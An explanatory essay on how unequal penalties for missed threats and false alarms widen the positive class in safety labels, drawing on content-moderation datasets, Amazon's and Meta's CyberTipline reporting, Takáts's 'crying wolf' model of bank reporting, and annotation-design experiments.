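# How institutional incentives widen the positive class in safety-relevant training labels

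## What a positive label is, and what it means for one to widen

Many systems that screen for danger learn from cases that people have already judged. For example, a moderator may have removed a comment, a benefits agency may have recorded a fraud, the police may have arrested a person on parole, or a paid rater may have called a chatbot's answer unsafe. Developers use these judgements as training labels. A system's positive class is the set of cases with the label it is trained to detect, such as "violating" or "fraud".

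The organisations responsible for the labels can be sued for missing a threat, but usually face no consequences for wrongly removing a harmless comment. This imbalance can widen the positive class beyond an organisation's written definition, and a model trained on the labels learns the wider class. The problem can arise in content moderation, fraud scoring, tools that predict reoffending, and the labelling of answers for reward models, which score a language model's outputs during its training.

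All four rely on supervised learning, in which a developer collects examples and pairs each with a label. For example, the developer might collect ten thousand user comments and label each one 1 if an annotator (the person or model assigning labels) judged it to be a threat, and 0 otherwise. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap between the model's outputs and those labels. The finished model gives each new comment a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how much the comment resembles those labeled 1. The training program uses only these labels, not a definition of a threat. If the annotators label rude jokes 1, the model fits its labels better by giving rude jokes high scores.

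### Four things called "threat"

When a platform wants to find threats in user comments, "threat" can refer to four different things, and people easily confuse them.

The *intended concept* is what the platform says it wants to detect. *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026) gives a usable definition of a threat: a statement meant to announce harm, injury or punishment to a target, mainly to intimidate or coerce. The *operational definition* is the rule that decides in practice whether a comment is labeled positive. It includes the written guidelines, the examples a supervisor gives in training, the annotators' habits, and the procedure for settling disagreements. The *recorded labels* are the column of 1s and 0s, including any mistakes. The *learned concept* is the pattern the model extracted from that column. A model that mostly reacts to the word "kill" might reproduce a good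 share of the labels and still have learned a concept nobody intended.

Social scientists have drawn similar distinctions for decades. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework with four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit "systematized" definition, the instruments (guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules), and the measurements those instruments yield. The intended concept corresponds roughly to the systematized definition, the operational definition to the instrument, and the labels to the measurements. Their framework has no separate level for the learned concept, which needs one here because a trained model judges comments that no annotator saw. The framework usefully separates arguments about whether a definition is right from arguments about whether the procedure follows it. Widening belongs to the second kind, because the operational definition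 changes to include cases that the intended concept excludes.

A one-word difference can open a gap of this kind. Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for toxicity, publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) points out that the annotation scheme accepted either condition alone, so the operational class contains the intended class plus comments that meet only one condition. A loosely drafted form was enough to widen the class, without any incentive to do so. The concept the model learned was different again. In Jigsaw's early evaluations, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, which neither version of the definition would justify.

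Bruni and colleagues give some idea of how large such gaps can be. Two annotators used the single definition above to relabel comments that had been marked as threats, or as something close to threats, in eight public datasets. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is complete agreement). They judged 325 of 1,457 threats in a Jigsaw dataset to be non-threats, along with 4,510 of 4,658 comments in a Telegram dataset with a "judicial-threat" label, many of them slogans like "Lock her up!". Because the annotators reread only comments already marked, they could not find threats that the original annotators had missed. The Telegram label was also presumably meant to include legal threats, so that result mostly shows two projects using one word for different concepts. This is a hazard for anyone who pools their data, but it is not evidence that either project's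 standard moved.

### Widening as a lower cut or an added dimension

We can assign each comment *x* a severity *s(x)*, on a scale that runs from grumbling through insults and vague threats to "I will kill you". Suppose the annotator marks a comment positive when *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the cut.

Researchers estimate scales like this from real ratings. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) arranges speech from positive statements about a group, through neutral speech, to calls for genocide. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a model of the same family in which every rater has a personal threshold. Its term for a high threshold is "severity", which is confusing because a severe rater in this sense marks fewer comments as hateful. If thresholds differ from person to person, an organisation's operational definition is a blend of many thresholds. That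 definition can widen because a supervisor presses everyone to lower their threshold, or only because the staff has changed.

When the cut falls from *t* to a lower value *t′*, the new positives are exactly the cases with *t′* ≤ *s(x)* < *t*. In *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, Lamaakal (2026) gives the example of a rule for suspicious transactions that moves from amounts above 5,000 to amounts above 3,000, so that only the records in between can change label. The number of new positives depends on how densely cases cluster in that range, and the size of the change to the rule is a poor guide to it. Where mild cases far outnumber grave ones, a slight drop in the cut can more than double the positive class.

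The class can also widen when the annotator starts counting a second quality, marking a comment if *s(x)* ≥ *t* or if *r(x)* reaches its own threshold. A platform policy reproduced in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) lists violent threats separately from wishes of harm, such as "I hope you get cancer and die." That sentence is viler than many threats, but its author doesn't declare an intention to do anything. An annotator who labels it a threat has added a different kind of act to the class. The annotation guidelines of *AEGIS* (2024), a content-safety project, extend "threat" in another way, to "material or any kind of loss", which could cover a promise to get someone fired. An auditor who checks only whether the average positive has become milder would catch a lowered threshold but could miss an added quality, since the comments it brings in may be quite severe.

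Real definitions differ in both cut and kind. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three language models label the same 3,249 texts under five published definitions of "protest". One definition counts a gathering of three people and another requires fifty, which is a difference of cut. One includes striking workers' pickets and its successor excludes them, which is a difference of kind. The share of texts labeled as protests ranged from 5.5 to 72 percent. Most of that spread came from the definitions, since the share for Google's Gemma model alone ranged from 9.1 to 68.6 percent. The researchers deliberately included borderline texts, so the spread would probably be smaller in an ordinary news feed.

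### Concept creep

Psychologists have described a similar process. Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual expansion of harm-related concepts. Concepts creep vertically when they take in less extreme cases, which matches the lower cut, and horizontally when they take in new kinds of case, which matches the added dimension. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021) illustrate this with bullying in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*. In the 1970s the word meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. It later spread horizontally to workplaces, shunning and the internet, and vertically to acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or targeted someone of equal or higher standing.

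The evidence for this idea is patchier than its fame suggests. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reviews studies of large text collections and reports horizontal broadening for "addiction", "bullying" and "trauma" in academic psychology, with mixed results for vertical creep. In *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) expected the words near those two terms to grow milder between 1970 and 2018, but the words grew more severe in both psychology abstracts and general American texts. The measure is indirect, though. In the abstracts, nearby clinical words such as "disorder" and "symptom" raised the severity score, and they would do so even if writers had begun to apply clinical vocabulary to ordinary worry.

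Concept creep is a change, over decades, in what a word means to a profession or a public. An operational definition can change within a week, after one memo, even when the word's ordinary meaning stays the same. Creep is therefore partly an analogy for label widening, and partly a rival explanation of it, because annotators apply the wider culture's sense of "threat" when they label. Haslam and colleagues also argue that creep has benefits, since people could act on negligent parenting once they counted it as abuse. A wider category can be better, but a widened label misleads the people who rely on it because they still have the old definition.

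### Precision, recall, prevalence and threshold

Suppose 10,000 comments arrive and 100 of them are threats under the platform's written definition. Prevalence, the share of all cases that are truly positive, is then 1 percent. A model scores every comment, and the platform flags those above a threshold. The table compares two thresholds using invented counts.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.4 |
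|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged (true positives) | 60 | 90 |
| Harmless comments flagged (false positives) | 20 | 210 |
| Threats missed (false negatives) | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless comments left alone (true negatives) | 9,880 | 9,690 |
| Precision: share of flagged comments that are threats | 60/80 = 75% | 90/300 = 30% |
| Recall: share of threats that the platform flags | 60/100 = 60% | 90/100 = 90% |

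Lowering the threshold catches 30 more threats and adds 190 false alarms. Real systems can use thresholds that produce few false alarms but miss many threats. Bruni and colleagues ran Perspective API on their relabelled data with a threshold of 0.7 and found a precision of 0.962 and a recall of 0.221 for explicit threats, which means that almost everything it flagged as a threat was one, but it missed nearly four in five.

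Calculating each of these figures requires deciding which comments are truly threats. A developer who uses the recorded labels to decide is measuring agreement with the operational definition. Even prevalence depends on the definition. The Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of posts from the social network Gab, records 918 threats among 86,529 posts, or about 1.1 percent. Bruni and colleagues reread the 918 and judged only 417 to be threats, which would lower the prevalence to roughly 0.5 percent.

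### Other reasons for a growing count

A platform that recorded 300 threats last year and 900 this year has not necessarily widened anything.

Annotators' random errors have no consistent direction. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked a turn of phrase in research papers as annoying or not, and each labelled 80 hidden repeats. One switched into "annoying" three times and out of it four times; the other switched in twice and never out. These counts show no clear drift, but they are too small to rule out a modest one. A changed rule moves labels mostly one way. When Mamaev and colleagues replaced a 2021 protest definition with its stricter 2024 edition, Gemma moved 264 texts from "include" to "exclude" and 10 the other way, and the other two models' changes were just as lopsided. The stricter definition narrowed the positive class, and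 a widening should produce the reverse pattern. The researchers also reworded definitions without altering their rules, which changed 5.6 to 12 percent of the protest labels, depending on the model, compared with 39.5 to 47.1 percent when they swapped definitions.

Widening has to be measured by comparing two rounds of labelling on the same items. Comparing labels with the truth can mislead when positives are rare, because random errors can enlarge the positive class even when no annotator's standard has changed. If 100 of 10,000 comments are threats, an annotator who errs at random on 2 percent of all comments misses 2 threats and wrongly marks 198 harmless comments. The annotator then records 296 threats, nearly three times the true number.

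To rule out a real rise in bad cases, a study can hold the cases fixed and vary only the standard. *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM* (Fabiano and Haslam, 2020) did this for the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, which critics say turns more people into patients with each edition. It collected 123 studies that had applied two consecutive editions to the same group of people. On average, the later edition yielded as many diagnoses as the earlier one (a risk ratio of 1.0), though Haslam and colleagues note that some diagnoses did expand, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and autism. Because the design compares written criteria, it cannot rule out that clinicians came to apply unchanged criteria more freely in practice. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* lists a growing tendency to diagnose among the reasons that recorded illness may rise without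 a matching rise in true prevalence.

Better detection also raises the count of positives. Perspective API's recall on implicit threats, those without openly violent words, was 0.005. A replacement that caught half of them would sharply raise the platform's count without any change to the definition. To tell this from widening, someone has to judge a sample of the new positives against the written definition, preferably without knowing when each was flagged. If the sampled positives meet the definition, detection has improved.

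A positive class can also widen through an open change of policy, which Lamaakal calls "rule-induced concept shift". A platform that adds death wishes to its threat policy, perhaps for good reasons, and announces the change has moved the intended concept and the operational definition together. The positive class grows but still matches its definition, and engineers can work out which old records need a new label. Outsiders have to guess at unannounced changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version of Perspective API, which Jigsaw had retrained without a changelog, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. This change narrowed the class, so we can't assume that an unannounced change widens it.

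### Evidence that an incentive was the cause

Showing that a boundary moved doesn't show why it moved. According to Haslam and colleagues' summary, writers on the spread of psychiatric categories name the professions, the drug and insurance industries and consumer organisations as drivers. A party's motive is a reason to look further, but four kinds of evidence would be stronger.

Timing is the easiest evidence to get. If a platform starts fining its contractor in March for missed threats, and the fine widens the positive label, the widening should begin after March. A drift already under way in January is evidence against the fine as the cause. But new guidelines and new staff tend to arrive with a new penalty, and timing cannot separate their effects from the penalty's.

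A comparison group can help separate the effect of a fine from other causes of widening. Suppose two teams label the same fixed set of comments before and after a fine is introduced for only one of them. The fined team goes from marking 4 percent as threats to marking 7 percent, and the other goes from 4 to 5. The estimated effect of the fine is the difference between the two increases, 2 percentage points. The 1-point increase common to both teams must come from something they share, perhaps the news or a gradual broadening of what people mean by "threat." The estimate is valid only if the two teams' rates would have changed by the same amount without the fine, which is easier to believe if they did so in earlier months.

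Internal documents can link a labeling rule to its motive. An instruction to mark doubtful comments as threats because of the fines would be strong evidence of that link. But it would show only what managers wanted, and annotators may ignore it, so the labels must also show the effect. The lack of such a document proves little, since a supervisor who questions every missed threat but no false alarms can convey the same rule without writing it down.

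The most persuasive evidence that an incentive widened the label is a reversal. If the platform drops the fine and the cut moves back up, slow cultural change becomes an unlikely explanation for the widening. If the cut stays where it is, the result is less informative, because the old incentive can affect labels long after the platform withdraws it. Annotators keep their habits, and a model trained on the widened labels may now suggest the label for each new comment.

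## How unequal penalties for misses and false alarms lower the bar

A fine for missed threats changes how sure an annotator has to be before marking a comment. Suppose an annotator thinks a comment has probability *p* of being a threat under the written definition. Marking it does damage only if the comment is harmless, so the expected cost of marking is (1 − *p*) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false positive. Leaving it unmarked does damage only if the comment is a threat, so the expected cost of leaving it is *p* × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a false negative. Marking is the cheaper choice when

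*p* × c_FN > (1 − *p*) × c_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If misses and false alarms carry the same penalty, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and the annotator marks any comment that is more likely than not to be a threat. If the penalty for a miss is nine times the penalty for a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The annotator marks a comment with an 11 percent chance of being a threat, even though they believe it is probably harmless. Only the ratio of the penalties matters, so doubling both doesn't change the threshold.

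A low threshold can be sensible. Most people would want a school to act on a bomb threat even if it is probably a hoax. But although the annotator's idea of a threat hasn't changed, the positive labels now include comments the annotator doubted were threats and marked only to avoid the penalty for a miss, along with those the annotator believed were threats. The operational definition has become "at least a one-in-ten chance of being a threat". The extra positives are more doubtful cases, such as song lyrics, private jokes, and messages that reach the annotator without their context. They need not be milder than the old ones, as they would be if the severity threshold had dropped. Precision falls, and it falls most where doubtful cases far outnumber clear ones.

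### Whose costs enter the sum

The rule gives a good result for everyone only if its two costs include everyone's losses, but an organisation usually counts only its own. Suppose a miss costs a platform 99 units in fines and bad press, and a false alarm costs it 1 unit of staff time. Its threshold is then 1/100, or 0.01. But the wrongly flagged person might also lose 10 units. If the platform had to cover that loss too, a false alarm would cost it 11 units and its threshold would be 11/110, or 0.1, which is ten times higher.

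| | What the organisation bears | What others bear |
|---|---|---|
| A miss | Fines, lawsuits, scandal, hard questions for staff | The victim suffers the harm |
| A false alarm | Staff time, perhaps an appeal or a lost customer | The flagged person may lose an account or a payment, or face the police; other agencies spend time checking |

The harm to the victim of a miss, like the harm to someone wrongly flagged, doesn't appear in the organisation's accounts. A company that faced no penalty for missed abuse could save money by flagging almost nothing, and legislators set fines partly to prevent that. A fine therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is too low. The risk of setting it too low grows when penalties for misses keep rising while false alarms cost the company almost nothing.

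Penalties for missed harm can be very large. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had broken a consumer-protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the whole judgment, including five years of mitigation, at $942 million. The jury penalised misleading statements about the risks to young users, not a failure to report a particular image, but other companies could reasonably take the sum as a guide to what missed harm may cost them.

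### The duty to report child abuse material

American law on child sexual abuse material contains this imbalance. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, section 2258A of title 18, requires an online service that gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the tipline and passes reports to the police. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* notes that the statute does not require services to search for the material, but fines those that knowingly fail to report. The neighbouring section in the U.S. Code (2022) limits providers' liability.

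U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), usually called the REPORT Act, raised the fines for services that fail to report but added no penalty for a wrong report. For services with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first failure and from $300,000 to $1 million for a later one. Smaller services face up to $600,000 for a first failure and $850,000 for a later one. The Act also extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and it made services preserve reported material for a year instead of 90 days.

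The threshold depends on the expected fine. Suppose, for illustration, that a false report costs a large platform $50 in staff time and that one withheld case in a thousand leads to a first fine. Under the old maximum, withholding a real case costs $150 on average, so the threshold is 50/200, or 0.25. Under the new maximum, it costs $850, so the threshold is 50/900, or about 0.06.

The fine applies only to knowing failures to report, so a service that honestly overlooks an image owes nothing, and a service that never scans will know of few images to report. The pressure falls on companies that scan and find possible matches. If such a company decides not to report a doubtful match, it may later have to defend that decision, whereas it is unlikely to be fined for reporting one. Even so, a million dollars is a small sum for the largest firms, and lawsuits and bad publicity probably matter more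 to them.

### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train AI models, and the scans produced 1,098,047 reports to the CyberTipline. Human reviewers checked the reports only after they had been sent. The reviewers confirmed 4,376, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.60 percent, which it now says were false positives. Amazon (2026) gave the same figures in an April letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee.

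Automated matching flagged these images, and no annotator judged them before the reports went out. The software reduces each file to a short fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. A tool can accept near matches to catch altered copies, but the looser the match it accepts, the more unrelated images it catches. In The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg story from January 2026, a spokesperson said that Amazon deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" and that this yielded a high share of false positives. The company believed it had over-reported to avoid missing something.

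Of the 1,098,047 flagged cases, 4,376 were real, a precision of 0.4 percent, or about 250 false alarms for each real case. The average flagged case is at least as likely to be real as the most doubtful one, so the threshold was at most 0.004. By the cost rule, choosing that threshold on purpose would make sense only if a miss were at least about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. Amazon may never have made that calculation. It knew its threshold was loose, but may not have known how loose until its reviewers had finished.

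Amazon also used one threshold to decide both whether to exclude an image from the training data and whether to report it. An over-inclusive threshold is easy to defend for exclusion, because wrongly dropping one picture from billions does almost no harm, while training on an abuse image is a serious matter. But a false report takes up other people's time. The company could have dropped every loose match and reported only close matches or those a reviewer had confirmed. It does something like this on its photo-storage service, Amazon Photos, where human reviewers verify the matches. That service reported 21,437 images in 2025.

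Amazon's stated wish to avoid misses is good evidence of motive, but it doesn't show whether the company feared a fine, a scandal, or a model trained on abuse images. The law can't be the whole explanation for the wider category, because other AI companies worked under the same statute and fines and reported far less. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they too scan training data and had reported what they found, and an NCMEC official described the reports from companies other than Amazon as a handful. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) gives a higher count of just over 12,000 reports of material found in training data, listed separately from Amazon's 1.1 million. The law made over-reporting safe, and Amazon's own choices about matching and review then widened the category.

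These false reports were also unusual in that they contained no information about a suspect or a location, so they probably led to few, if any, false accusations. The burden fell on NCMEC's staff, who could do nothing with the reports.

### Meta's tips and the police who receive them

Meta made nearly 11 million reports in 2025, usually about the accounts of real people. At the New Mexico trial in 2026, Jonathan Talley, commander of the state's Internet Crimes Against Children unit, testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". Because nobody at Meta had viewed the content first, officers needed a warrant to view the contents of about 75 percent of the reports, a higher rate than for any other platform. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court adopted this in its findings and described the burden on the police and the courts.

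Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*, reports the testimony of Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline. She said that about two-thirds of such police units across the country had at one time declined Meta's tips because their quality had fallen so far. Memes came in repeatedly, and reports about hacked accounts named only the original owner, which sent officers to the wrong person. McNulty also said that the reports had improved over the last two years or so.

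Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law for the company's over-reporting of potentially useless tips, according to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026). In a letter to Grassley, Meta (2026) wrote that its reports of online enticement surged from 2024, "driven in part" by the REPORT Act, for which it had run 16 compliance projects.

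The defence is partly right. Congress did add enticement to the reporting duty in May 2024, and a company that reports enticement for that reason is following a publicly announced change in the intended concept. But some of the new reports went further. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC created a separate type of report for sexualised conversations "without aggravating factors", so that these would no longer go straight to police units. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Meta has since changed its process to ensure that its reports meet the legal threshold. The change suggests that some earlier reports did not, and it is the best sign in Meta's case that the operational definition had become broader than the law.

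Much of the other evidence doesn't fit the defence. McNulty had written to Meta in 2023 about problems that were already years old, so the larger fines of 2024 cannot have caused them. No statute requires a company to skip a human check. Meta also expanded its scanning of Instagram, which sent police a wave of near-duplicate reports in mid-2025. But not every fault was Meta's. In January 2026, Meta discovered that a coding error at NCMEC had been sending lower-priority reports directly to police units, and it says that fixing the error cut the number of reports they received about matters other than abuse images by roughly 45 percent. Both Meta's executives and the state's witnesses had a stake in the trial, which is a reason to rely more on the details they agree on than on words like "trash" and "industry-leading".

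Counting "junk" tips is also a poor way to estimate how many labels were wrong. An officer may find a tip useless because the image shows no abuse, or because the tip duplicates an earlier one, lacks a location, or concerns a widely shared meme. A meme that meets the legal definition is a true positive, and a platform must report it even if the police can do little with it. Meta's age classifier produced a different kind of error. It predicts when users who claim to be adults are really minors, and when it is wrong, the police may receive a conversation between two adults as a report of child exploitation. To measure widening, an auditor would have to separate these groups, which the testimony doesn't do.

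Interviews from before the REPORT Act help show what else pushes companies towards automatic reporting. *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study, drew on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society. Officers said that volume was only part of their problem. Two reports might each concern one person who had uploaded one image, with nothing to show which person was also abusing a child. Platforms often sent matches that no employee had looked at, either because they lacked reviewers or because they wanted to spare staff from seeing the material. These motives are ordinary, and the second is humane, but they have the same effect as a fear of fines, because the platform avoids the work of checking and the police have to ask a judge for a warrant.

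The same interviews show that NCMEC, which sees most of the false alarms, is in a weak position to make platforms take notice of them and correct the bar. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC counts as a government entity or agent. If it told platforms what to look for, their searches might become warrantless government searches, and courts could throw out the evidence. NCMEC therefore hesitates even to put best practices in writing.

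### Why higher fines can make reports less informative

Banks face a similar duty to report suspicious transactions. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) mathematically models what happens when a government fines banks only for misses.

In the model, a transaction is money laundering with probability α. A bank that pays to monitor it receives a high or low signal that is correct with probability δ. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which costs *c*. The government sees the report but not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine *F*.

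A low signal doesn't clear a transaction completely. The chance that it is laundering after all, which Takáts writes as β₀, is

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ].

If the bank doesn't report a low-signal transaction, it expects to lose β₀ × I₀ × *F*, where I₀ is the chance that the government learns the truth about an unreported transaction. Once that expected loss exceeds *c*, the bank reports low-signal transactions as well. The reasoning is the same as in the cost-ratio rule, except that the bank pays *c* for every report, right or wrong, so its threshold is *c*/(I₀ × *F*). Since β₀ is never zero, a large enough fine always makes the bank report everything.

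In a hypothetical example, a bank has 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and a signal that is correct 80 percent of the time. The signal is high for 80 of the laundering cases and 180 of the 900 honest ones. With a moderate fine, the bank reports these 260, and 31 percent of the reports are correct. With a very high fine, it reports all 1,000, and 10 percent are correct. An office with time for 100 investigations would find about 31 laundering cases with the moderate fine and 10 with the very high one. The higher fine raises the bank's recall from 80 to 100 percent, but the reports no longer help investigators choose which transactions to examine.

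Very low fines also fail, because the bank then doesn't monitor. In the model, prosecutions first rise with the fine and then fall back to where they began, a pattern Takáts calls the "Information Laffer curve". A fine that high is worse for society than no fine, because the bank pays to monitor and to file reports that contain no information. Takáts suggests lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that only the incentive remains. He also concludes that the more harmful the crime, the lower the fine should be. Governments investigate grave crimes harder, so the bank is more likely to be caught failing to report one. The bank responds to that chance multiplied by the fine, so a smaller fine is enough.

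He warns that a technology making filing cheaper can cause crying wolf even if the fine stays the same, because filing costs discourage a bank from reporting everything. This applies directly to automated scanning, since an automatic report like Amazon's costs its sender almost nothing.

The evidence for the model is suggestive. By one count, American fines for money laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, yet prosecutions peaked in 1999. The agency that collects the reports complained that banks were filing them whether or not they had suspicions. But these are national totals, and prosecutors' priorities may well have changed after the attacks of September 2001.

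Better data from Italy support a milder conclusion. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections, with other banks as the comparison group. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts, whose curve has a rising part in which pressure makes banks monitor properly. So when pressure and reports rise together, we can't conclude that banks are crying wolf without checking the quality of the additional reports.

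### A low bar with a human check behind it

Takáts assumes that no one can later reconstruct what the bank knew when it judged a transaction. But a reviewer can look at an image again. This gives companies a good defence of a low threshold, since the first flag only sends the image for a second look.

If a person checks every flag before anything else happens, a false flag costs no more than the check, *r*. Provided the reviewer is reliable, sending a case to review is worthwhile when *p* × c_FN > *r*, or *p* > *r*/c_FN. If a check costs $1 and a miss costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.001. That is below the precision of Amazon's scan, in which reviewers had to look at about 251 items for each one they confirmed. Assuming 30 seconds per item, that comes to about two hours of work per confirmed image and some 9,000 hours in total. Many people would consider that time well spent, although reviewers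 have to look at the material. Amazon's loose threshold was defensible as a way to choose what to review, but Amazon was wrong to send the reports before reviewing them.

Meanwhile, people counted the flags. The tipline's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and Amazon had ticked it for its training-data reports. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, traces what followed. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. About 380,000 of those reports were Amazon's, and none of them concerned an AI-generated image. A press release for a Senate bill repeated the alarm. NCMEC learned only in January 2026 that many of the reports did not involve abuse material. For half a year, the public and lawmakers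 badly misunderstood the problem, and the later review could not undo any decisions they had made in that time.

The defence of a low threshold fails when platforms send unchecked flags to the police, who can't review them as easily. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless the platform viewed it first. An officer may therefore have to apply to a judge to make a check that would take a company employee half a minute. This leaves the officer less time for reports about children in danger, so a threshold meant to prevent misses can lead the police to miss real cases.

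Companies have begun to check material before they report it. After Grassley opened his inquiry in April 2026, Amazon introduced human review of anything it finds on the public web before reporting it, and in August NCMEC told him that all eight companies he had questioned had significantly improved their reporting. The maximum fines had not changed, but false alarms now brought bad press and letters from a senator, which discourage them roughly as Takáts's reporting fee would. The timing fits the cost rule, although NCMEC had also been pressing some of these companies for years, and Meta had begun fixing its reporting before the inquiry.

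Unreviewed flags can also become training labels, as platforms' removal decisions often do. Using them is tempting because a log of a million flags seems to provide a million labels with no extra work. Amazon hasn't said that it used its flags this way. Anyone who trained a model on them would be giving it about 250 harmless images labeled positive for every real one, with nothing to show that the flags were precautionary. The model could then learn that caution as part of the concept. A later retraction corrects NCMEC's count but doesn't change a model already trained on the flags.

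Even a quick human review helps only if the reviewer faces different incentives from those that shaped the flagging system. Suppose the reviewer's manager also punishes misses nine times as heavily as false alarms. The reviewer will then confirm any image that still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being abuse material, and the image will be recorded as "verified by a human".

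## How the annotation task shifts the boundary

How an organisation sets up labelling can change which comments count as threats, even if nobody is fined for missing one. Suppose a user writes "You'd better not show up on Saturday" under a post about an amateur football match. This could be a threat or banter between rival teams. The organisation chooses the question annotators answer, the layout of their screen, the comments in their queue, the rule for doubtful cases and the method for combining their answers. Any of these choices can change the comment's label from 0 (not a threat) to 1 (a threat).

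### Asking about features or about the rule

A platform with a rule against threats can ask its annotators whether a comment breaks the rule. Or it can ask whether the comment has a feature that the rule forbids, such as threatening language, and automatically record a violation if the answer is yes. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two methods produce different labels, although logically they should produce the same ones.

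The researchers invented a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a pet code for an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code banned three features. For example, a dog broke the pet code if it was large, was badly groomed or looked aggressive. For each code they collected 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition. In the *descriptive* condition, people didn't see the rule and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a yes to any of the three as a violation. In the *normative* condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

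The feature questions produced more violations under all four codes. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to "violation" was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and pets, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The gap was much larger for some items. Results differed significantly between the two conditions for 3.5 percent of the forum comments and 37.8 percent of the meals. Among contentious meals, on which at least 20 percent of the descriptive labels disagreed, the figure was 63 percent.

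Errors accumulating across questions could account for part of the gap. If people wrongly say yes to each feature 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will give at least one wrong yes across three questions 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.95³). But this can't be the whole explanation, because for 11 of the 12 features, people in the normative condition were also less likely to mark the feature as present.

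Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. People who know the rule also know the context, so a third group answered the feature questions after learning, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed significantly from the direct judgements of the rule. For meals and pets, they did not differ significantly from the answers of people without the context. Asking whether an item complied with the rule rather than broke it made no significant difference, nor did asking for the verdict after the features rather than before. The gap also remained when the researchers controlled for demographic differences between the groups.

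They then trained a model on each kind of label and tested it against direct judgements of new items. Under all four codes, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and had higher false-positive rates. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data. On the forum comments, where results varied a good deal between training runs, switching to direct judgements raised accuracy by 5.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for switching to a larger model.

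The researchers suggest that people consider it worse to wrongly say that a dog breaks the pet code than to wrongly call it large, because the first mistake may harm the dog's owner. Under the cost-ratio rule, a more serious false alarm raises the threshold, so people label close calls as non-violations. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how serious people considered each mistake, and no one could have lost an apartment because of their answers.

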